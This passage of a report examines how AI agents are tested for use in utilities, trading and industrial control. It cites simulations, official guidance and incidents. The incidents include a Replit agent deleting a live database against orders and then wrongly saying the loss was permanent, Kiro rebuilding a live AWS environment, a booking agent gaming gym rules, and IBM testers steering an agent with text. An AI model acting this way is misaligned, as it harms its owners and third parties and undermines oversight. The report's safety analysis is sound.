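### Published tests and exposed services

Developers publish little about how they test their agents. The 2025 AI Agent Index, compiled by researchers at Cambridge, MIT and other universities, covers 30 widely used agents. It found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of them, and no information about tests by outsiders for 23. Some of these developers must have run tests without publishing the results, but a utility or broker that buys an agent can't take those results into account. Even a published test will not have covered the utility's own pumps or the broker's own orders.

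Testing an agent is also harder than testing a PLC, which does the same thing on the test bench as at the pumping station if the readings are the same. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cybersecurity agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, explains that an agent's test results can change with small differences in wording and only partly reflect real conditions. Agents may also behave differently when they are being evaluated. The agencies conclude that these weaknesses make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably.

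Trading agents that anyone can download often lack limits enforced outside the language model. Wang and Saxena examined 15 academic designs, seven of which came with code. None of the seven had a stop-loss (an automatic sale once losses reach a set amount) or a position limit enforced outside the model. Two ran code written by the model directly on the user's computer without isolating it. Four lacked a component that their own paper or documentation described, and in one case the missing component was the agent that was supposed to manage risk.

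These are research projects, and none of the released code could send an order to a market. Anyone who wants to trade with it has to add that ability, and could add a limit at the same time. Still, the most popular design has over 100,000 stars (user bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub, and Wang and Saxena write that builders of live agents copy a few published designs.

Internet scans are another indication of how quickly companies are installing AI. Censys found about 183,000 addresses with publicly reachable AI services in October 2025 and more than 294,000 in early 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The later figure is about 60% higher and more than twice the number of exposed industrial control devices. The counts include many services that are not agents, and some of the increase may be due to Censys getting better at recognising AI products.

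Two of the fastest-growing products, Langflow and LiteLLM, are more directly relevant. The number of exposed copies of Langflow, a tool for building agents, rose by 169% in nine months. Langflow has had 18 known vulnerabilities since 2024, and attackers have exploited four of them. Some let a stranger run programs on the computer without logging in. LiteLLM connects a company's software to several commercial language models and stores the access keys for all of them. The number of exposed copies of LiteLLM nearly doubled while attackers were exploiting a flaw that also requires no login.

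If a water utility built an agent with a copy of Langflow that was exposed to the internet, and let the agent change the pumps' set points, an intruder could change them too. Unlike the designers of Modbus in 1979, the makers of such software could expect it to end up on the internet. The utility could check whether its copy was exposed by trying to open the service from an outside computer.

### A database, a cloud service and a gym

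In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a business community for software founders, was building an application with an AI agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission. It deleted his live database anyway, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It then told him he could not undo the deletion, but he recovered the data.

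Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began to separate test databases from live ones automatically and started work on a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything. Unlike Lemkin's instruction, which the model had to interpret, both remedies limit the agent whatever it concludes. An agent without access to the live database cannot delete it. Separating test systems from live ones was ordinary practice long before AI agents, so someone could easily have identified this safeguard beforehand.

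The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers at Amazon Web Services had let Kiro, the company's coding agent, change a live system. According to unnamed sources, Kiro decided to delete and rebuild the system's environment, which caused a 13-hour interruption in December 2025. Amazon blamed human error, saying that an engineer had broader permissions than intended and that the same thing could have happened with any other tool or by hand. It said the interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one region. It has since required a second person to review access to live systems.

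Amazon is probably right that the permissions were too broad. Its explanation resembles NERC's refusal to list the alarm failure as a cause of the 2003 blackout. But the agent's behavior could also have contributed. An engineer with the same permissions might have hesitated before deleting a live environment, and a company that gives an agent those permissions needs to know whether the agent would hesitate too.

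In the best-documented case from 2026, an AI assistant in Australia was trying to book gym classes for its owner. It altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The owner had not approved either step, and the agent could not restore the other customer's place. ABC News reported this on 10 August. The next day, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published advice that described the behaviour as specification gaming, in which an agent achieves its stated goal in a way that conflicts with what the user wanted.

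The harm was trivial, but the gym could hardly have prevented it by testing someone else's agent. It could have tested its own booking system by trying to break the rules as an ordinary customer. According to a commentary in POWER Magazine, agents have also affected outside companies while being tested in 2026.

These cases show what can go wrong but not how often, because nobody publishes the number of tasks that agents complete without trouble. None involved industrial equipment, but in each one the agent had more access than its task required, and the owner of a control system could also give an agent too much access.

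### The official advice

In the strongest official statement about language models in industrial control, CISA and its partners write that the models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology, because they may be too unreliable and can invent plausible but false information. The agencies do not rule out all AI control, but they advise owners to limit active control by AI without a person in the loop and warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them.

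For the water tank, following CISA's advice might look like this:

1. The utility first asks whether ordinary software would do the job, since CISA recommends considering established technology before AI.
2. Engineers try the agent on a simulated tank, then on a spare PLC with real wiring, and only then on the live system.
3. The plant sends readings out to the agent, which has no permanent connection into the control network.
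4. The agent proposes a new set point, and an operator approves it.
5. If the agent's proposals fall outside agreed limits, the pump goes back to its ordinary program or to manual control.

It is hard to decide what counts as a safety decision. Letting the water level in the tank fall from 2 metres to half a metre before the pump starts looks like a business decision because it would save money when electricity is expensive, but the hydrants might run dry if a fire broke out that evening. An agent could make hundreds of such decisions without anyone having classified them as safety decisions.

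The guidance of May 2026 from the Australian Signals Directorate, CISA and others covers agents in general and refers readers to the earlier document for industrial systems. It is stricter than that document about where to use agents, advising organisations to give them only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never grant them broad access to critical systems. Yet it opens by stating that agents "increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence sectors" and support mission-critical work. Unless all of those uses are low-risk, some organisations have already gone further than the agencies recommend.

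One of the guidance's invented examples describes something close to an untested role. A company lets an agent handle purchasing, gives it wide access to finance, e-mail and contracts, and reviews these permissions only once, when the agent starts work. Other agents gradually come to rely on its output. An attacker then breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses and can use it to approve payments, while the logs record only a trusted agent doing its job. The agencies recommend increasing an agent's access in stages, checking its permissions at every request and cutting them back after a failure.

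They also want a person to approve any action that would do a lot of damage or be hard to reverse, and they want the system's designers, not the agent, to decide which actions those are. This is compatible with Breeden's view that people cannot approve everything. Requiring approval works well when an agent tries to delete a database or shut down a pump. It helps less with trading agents, because each $2,000 sale is minor and nobody would ask a person to approve it, even if 15,000 other agents were about to make the same sale.

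CISA says its guidance is voluntary. It also notes that AI may not meet the safety standards for industrial equipment, and that international technical standards for AI were mostly written for office computers. A utility that wanted an agent certified for work on its pumps might therefore struggle to find a suitable standard.

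## Experiments with AI agents, and how far the comparison holds

AI agents do not yet have a record of accidents comparable to Knight's or Bellingham's, so the best evidence about how they fail comes from experiments. Researchers have had them trade in a simulated market, help a simulated chemical plant recover from faults, and defend a copy of a small water system. The market crashed, but the plant usually kept running, partly because its designers had put limits on the agents from the start.

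### Three models and a false headline

Wang and Saxena found that none of the 15 academic trading designs they examined describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model to answer. The most popular design, TradingAgents, took more than four minutes to make a decision even in its fastest configuration. Knight's router built up nearly $600 million of unwanted positions in four minutes. None of the designs both recorded the source of a news item and required a second source before acting on it.

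To see what harm this might do, the two researchers tested gpt-5.6-luna, deepseek-v4-flash and gemini-3.5-flash. Each prompt described recent prices and a holding of 300 shares, and half the prompts added an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. The model had to reply with one order to buy, sell or hold. When the prompt included the report, DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and Luna sold in 77% of cases. Each sale covered all or nearly all of the holding.

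The models differed more when there was no news. Luna never traded on prices alone. DeepSeek sold 89% of the time when the price had just dropped 6% and the holding was already losing money, while Gemini often bought after a fall.

Wang and Saxena also replayed hoaxes that had moved real markets. All three models sold everything in response to the fake press release that cost the company Emulex $2.2 billion of its market value within 16 minutes in 2000. Gemini seemed to do better with a false tweet about Barack Obama that hackers sent from the Associated Press account in 2013. It sold in only 28% of cases, and most of its other replies mentioned the hack or called the tweet a hoax. But when the researchers changed "Barack Obama" to "the President", it sold in 96% of cases. Gemini had apparently memorized the original example, so testing it on that tweet alone would have overstated its ability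 to spot false news. Famous accidents are therefore poor tests for models trained on accounts of them.

### 400 agents in one market

The researchers then filled a simulated market with agents that made the same choices as the models. The market trades a single share worth $100. Each agent holds 300 shares, decides every four minutes and sells its whole holding in one order. Other traders buy when the price is too low, at a rate of 80 shares a second for every dollar below $100. A steady sale therefore lowers the price until these buyers can absorb it:

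fall in dollars ≈ shares sold per second ÷ 80

For example, selling 120,000 shares over ten minutes means selling 200 a second, so the price should fall by $2.50. In the simulation it fell by 2.6%. Selling 220,000 shares over five minutes, to imitate the 2010 crash, should lower the price by $9.17. It fell by 9.2%.

If the false report reaches 14 out of every 15 agents in a group of 400, the group will sell about 112,000 shares within four minutes. The formula gives a fall of $5.83, but the average fall was 9.6%. The fall was probably larger than the formula gives because each agent sold its 300 shares in a single order, which moves the price at once, and moves it further when the market is already unsettled. With 200 agents, splitting each sale into four smaller orders prevented the crash.

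The table shows the average deepest fall when all the agents behave like DeepSeek.

| Agents and safeguards | False headline | Ordinary large sale | Crash like 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, no safeguards | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| 400 agents, news needs a second source | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| 400 agents, position and loss limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, automatic freeze on orders | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
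| 400 agents, limits and freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

Wang and Saxena count a fall of at least 5% as a crash. The headline caused one in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents and 92% with 200. With 300 or more agents, all three models crashed the market in every run. The result for the 2010-style crash depends much more on the model. Gemini agents deepened it only to 10.8%, and Luna agents had no effect.

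The freeze stops new orders for ten minutes after an unusually fast fall, without input from the language model. The loss limit stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position, but the agent keeps its shares. When the researchers instead used a stop-loss, which sells the shares at the same threshold, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs, because each wave of sales pushed more agents past their limits. Portfolio insurance had the same weakness in 1987. A limit that protects one investor can harm a market when everyone uses it, so limits also need to be tested together.

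The trading pause that US exchanges adopted after 2010 never triggered in 300 runs of the headline test. The pause compares the price with its five-minute average, and the agents sold over four minutes, so the average fell along with the price. The automatic freeze worked better, but it stopped Gemini agents 2.4 times in a typical calm hour. Staff might well loosen a control that interrupts them that often, as Citigroup's staff did during the pandemic.

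### What the simulation leaves out

The 400 agents all hold the same thinly traded share. In a market five times deeper, it took 1,500 agents to cause the crash, equal to about 1% of the accounts Robinhood has reported. But those accounts hold many different shares, and their owners may use different models.

The timing also made a crash more likely. When each agent had its own cycle of one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of runs, although 600 still did so in 97%. Giving the agents a mix of five investor personalities cut the crash rate with 200 DeepSeek agents from about 92% to 4%, but made no difference with 400.

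The researchers used much simpler agents than the 15 designs, none of which traded in this market. These agents could not look for a second source or ask their owners. This limit might matter for Luna, which did not sell on two of the hoaxes and usually gave the need for confirmation as the reason. A more elaborate prompt, in which analysts summarised the news and a risk manager urged caution, did not help with the invented headlines. DeepSeek still sold in at least 25 of every 27 cases.

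The simulation also has no broker that notices the problem and disconnects its customers. For these reasons, it can't show how many agents a real market could tolerate. It does show how sales that each look sensible can together cause a crash, and that a developer could discover how a model reacts to one false headline with only a few hundred queries.

### A chemical plant with safety functions

Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, gave language models a simulated plant that turns isopropanol into acetone. It has eight control loops, 22 alarms, five pairs of pumps and 11 independent safety functions, which can stop the plant whatever the agent wants. The agent does the work of an operator dealing with a fault:

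1. A statistical monitor notices that readings have left their normal range for three samples in a row.
2. Software or a language model ranks the possible causes and looks up the affected equipment in a map of the plant.
3. The agent proposes up to three commands, such as reducing the feed or starting a spare pump.
4. A checker accepts the proposal or sends it back, and the agent has at most four attempts.
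5. The ordinary controllers carry out what the checker accepted, and the safety functions stay active.

Without an agent, 18 of the 20 fault scenarios stopped the plant, at a notional cost of $399,000. With a checker and one of three small models, five to eight did, which cut that cost by $209,000 to $265,000. The case without an agent apparently had no human operator either, so the experiment doesn't show that the models would outperform one. A stop was mostly a commercial loss, since the safety functions were working as intended.

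The most useful result comes from the weakest model, Llama 3.2 3B, which let the plant stop 13 times when it had no checker. Fixed rules that checked whether the agent had the authority and evidence for each command reduced this to 7. When a second copy of the same model judged the proposals instead, the plant stopped 15 times. With so few scenarios, the difference between 13 and 15 could be chance, but the second copy didn't reduce the number of stops.

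Some checkers tested each proposal on a perfect copy of the simulated plant. A real utility's model of its own pumps would be less accurate. In four scenarios, no single command the researchers tried could have saved the plant, so better AI models would have had to combine several commands to change the result.

### When to restart a water tank

Le and Stadler (2026), in *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, built a software copy of a network similar to the town's water system, with two tanks, two PLCs and three operator computers. An attacker who has already entered the office network tries to reach the tanks. A defending agent decides every 30 seconds whether to do nothing, reset a computer, reset a tank's control process or reset everything. A reset removes the attacker but can interrupt the plant.

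This agent learned by trial and error in a simulation and is not a language model. Its only information is six counts of network traffic. The researchers recorded 40,000 half-minute periods, or 14 days of running, to find out what those counts look like during an attack.

An agent loses 10 points for each period that a tank is under the attacker's control, and 3 points for resetting a tank. A simple rule would therefore reset a tank once the chance of tampering exceeded 30%, since 0.3 × 10 = 3. The best trained agent beat a rule of this kind in simulation. On the software copy, it performed almost as well as an agent that could see everything the attacker did.

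But the penalty for a reset is always 3 points, whether the tank is full or nearly dry. The agent doesn't know the water level, so it could restart the pump's controls while firefighters were emptying the tank. Le and Stadler acknowledge that they have not yet considered operational safety and plan to do so on an industrial test system. Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* that the best agent estimates the attacker's progress using a model of the attacker's behavior, which a real utility wouldn't have.

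The final test lasted about 50 hours in total. Even if the agent had made no bad resets in that time, its true rate could plausibly be as high as one every 17 hours.

Other experiments are less like daily operation. *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025) describes a small language model that proposes control actions for a simulated nuclear reactor. Its average power error fell from 10.05% to 0.61% as the training data grew from 1,000 scenarios to 100,000. It came within 5% of the target in 97.4% of cases and missed by more than that in about one in 38.

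*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on grid studies, using a hidden program to recalculate their answers. According to the paper, earlier benchmarks did not directly test whether an agent could carry out such a study. Developers don't always add such a check, and *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) found that most of the earlier systems it compared passed on a conventional program's results without a separate verification step.

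### IBM's tests of two products

Commercial agents go through more review than research prototypes but can have much the same weaknesses. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two products that IBM's security researchers tested in 2025. One proposed fixes for software bugs, and the other let customers build their own agents.

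Outsiders could use text to steer the bug-fixing agent into actions its owners had not intended. In both products, the testers could run their own programs on the computers that hosted the agents, and those computers were poorly separated from other systems. Security engineers have long known about these kinds of weakness, so someone could have specified tests for them before release.

The developers had relied on protections that didn't suit an agent. One team treated a user's request for help as consent to everything the agent then did, although the user could not see all the instructions the agent would read. The team also assumed that its cloud system was secure enough because it had hosted ordinary applications before. But this role was untested, because programs on the same computers could now write and run new code.

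These two products show that a company can have a strict review process and still omit the crucial test, but two examples are too few to establish how common such weaknesses are.

### Why the pattern may repeat

Like the modems at pumping stations, AI agents save someone a trip or an hour's work, but the risk often falls on somebody else. A developer who treats a user's request as consent to anything the agent does has shifted responsibility to the user, much as British banks once did to customers who disputed cash withdrawals.

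The security researcher Johann Rehberger has applied the idea of normalised deviance to AI, arguing that companies come to trust unreliable models because nothing has gone wrong so far. An agent that has handled 1,000 alarms correctly will seem ready for more authority, although its record is still consistent with an error rate of 3 in 1,000. Robert Lee of Dragos has warned that pressure from boards and investors is already reducing the time for tests.

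Agents' roles are also growing in ways that don't require a new model. According to Wang and Saxena, Robinhood announced in July 2026 that all its US customers could let an agent trade options. Suppose an agent sells a contract that obliges its owner to buy 100 shares at $100 each, and buys another that lets the owner sell 100 shares at $95 each. Together the contracts bring in $100, and the owner can lose at most $400. If the agent leaves out the second contract, the possible loss rises to $9,900. An agent that has only traded shares, however well, has never had to avoid this mistake.

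The researchers' own comparison with history is less convincing. They liken unused code in two of the published trading designs to the dormant function that ruined Knight. Knight's old code was dangerous because a flag could start it, whereas the unused parts of these designs include a risk-averse mode, where the problem is that a safeguard never runs.

The research firm Gartner (2026) expects that misconfigured AI will shut down critical infrastructure in at least one G20 country before the end of 2028. This deserves some scepticism, because Gartner advises companies on technology and "misconfigured AI" could include a wrong setting in an ordinary forecasting model. Gartner analyst Wam Voster, quoted by IT-Online, says the cause may be "a well-intentioned engineer, a flawed update script, or a misplaced decimal". All of these could happen without AI, as the Bellingham and CrowdStrike failures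 showed. Even if the prediction comes true, it may offer little evidence about agents.

### Why it may not

Plant engineers have so far been more cautious than brokers and mostly leave decisions to people. According to Le and Stadler, security guidelines for industrial systems leave the response to an intrusion largely to human operators. *NuHF Claw* (2026), a paper on nuclear control rooms, calls plausible but invented operating steps an "unacceptable threat" and reports a growing consensus that AI should be tied to conventional engineering models.

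Engineers were cautious in 1960 too, but much of the protection they kept, such as analog backups, disappeared as computers became cheaper and more familiar. Today's caution is therefore good evidence of how AI agents will be used over the next few years, but it becomes weaker evidence over the next thirty.

Rules and limits are better than they were when earlier software took over critical infrastructure. A broker's automatic checks also apply to orders from agents, but they would probably miss 400 small sales arriving at once.

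AI could also make testing much cheaper. The survey *When control meets large language models* (2026) lists several systems that write programs for industrial controllers, including Agents4PLC, which also verifies them. Suppose an AI wrote the PLC program for the tank, along with a proof that the pump stops above 5 metres and whenever the sensor reading is impossible. A small, separate program could check each step of the proof, so the utility would not have to trust the AI. At Darlington, comparable work by hand took 35 person-years. If most of that labour became automatic, inspecting the software of thousands of small water systems might be affordable.

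The proof would cover the PLC program but not an agent that changed the program's set points. The safest use of AI in many plants may be to write and check ordinary control software, then leave that software to run the equipment.

However, cost was not the main obstacle to testing in many of the earlier failures. The tests that would have exposed Knight's old code or a utility's open modem would have cost almost nothing, but nobody thought of them or nobody was responsible for them. AI might suggest tests that people overlook, such as cutting the sensor cable, but it can't make a modem's installer, the phone company and the utility agree on which of them should run the tests.

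### Where agents differ from earlier software

Control systems used to vary from site to site, which limited how far one error or attack could spread. A single language model may serve thousands of sites. Suppose 100 towns let agents built on the same model manage their tanks, and the model misreads a storm warning as a reason to save electricity. All 100 could enter the storm with low tanks. Buying models from different companies reduces this risk less than it seems to. Wang and Saxena cite a study of more than 350 language models. On one set of tests, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

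One advantage of sharing a model is that its supplier can correct an error everywhere at once. Owners of old PLCs may wait years for a fix or never install it. But a bad update can spread just as quickly, as CrowdStrike's did.

Agents also don't always act the same way in the same situation. If one makes a dangerous choice in 2% of runs on a particular alarm, a tester who tries that alarm once has a 98% chance of seeing nothing wrong. The tester would need 149 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) says there is no widely accepted standard for how much testing an agent needs. It cites a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7% to 8% of tests covered matters such as security, speed or recovery from faults.

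One suggestion is to test agents for properties that should hold in every run. A utility can't predict the exact words an agent will write about a low tank, but it can check that the set point never goes below 2 metres. Engineers can also leave that check running after testing, as an independent limit.

Frequent updates make old test results less useful. TradingAgents dates from 2024 but now uses GPT-6 Sol by default, so its original published results came from a different model. Aldridge, An and colleagues (2026) warn in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* that agents which keep learning complicate the usual methods of validation because their behaviour changes.

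Adoption is probably faster as well. Six years after a computer first ran part of the Port Arthur refinery, the United States had about 400 process-control computers. Robinhood opened to agents in 2026 and had reported more than 150,000 agentic accounts by September. The numbers are not directly comparable, because accounts are much easier to open than refinery computers are to install. But the early computers spread slowly enough for engineers to learn from one plant before they equipped the next, while a broker can give every customer the same new kind of agent before anyone has seen how the first ones behave in a falling market.
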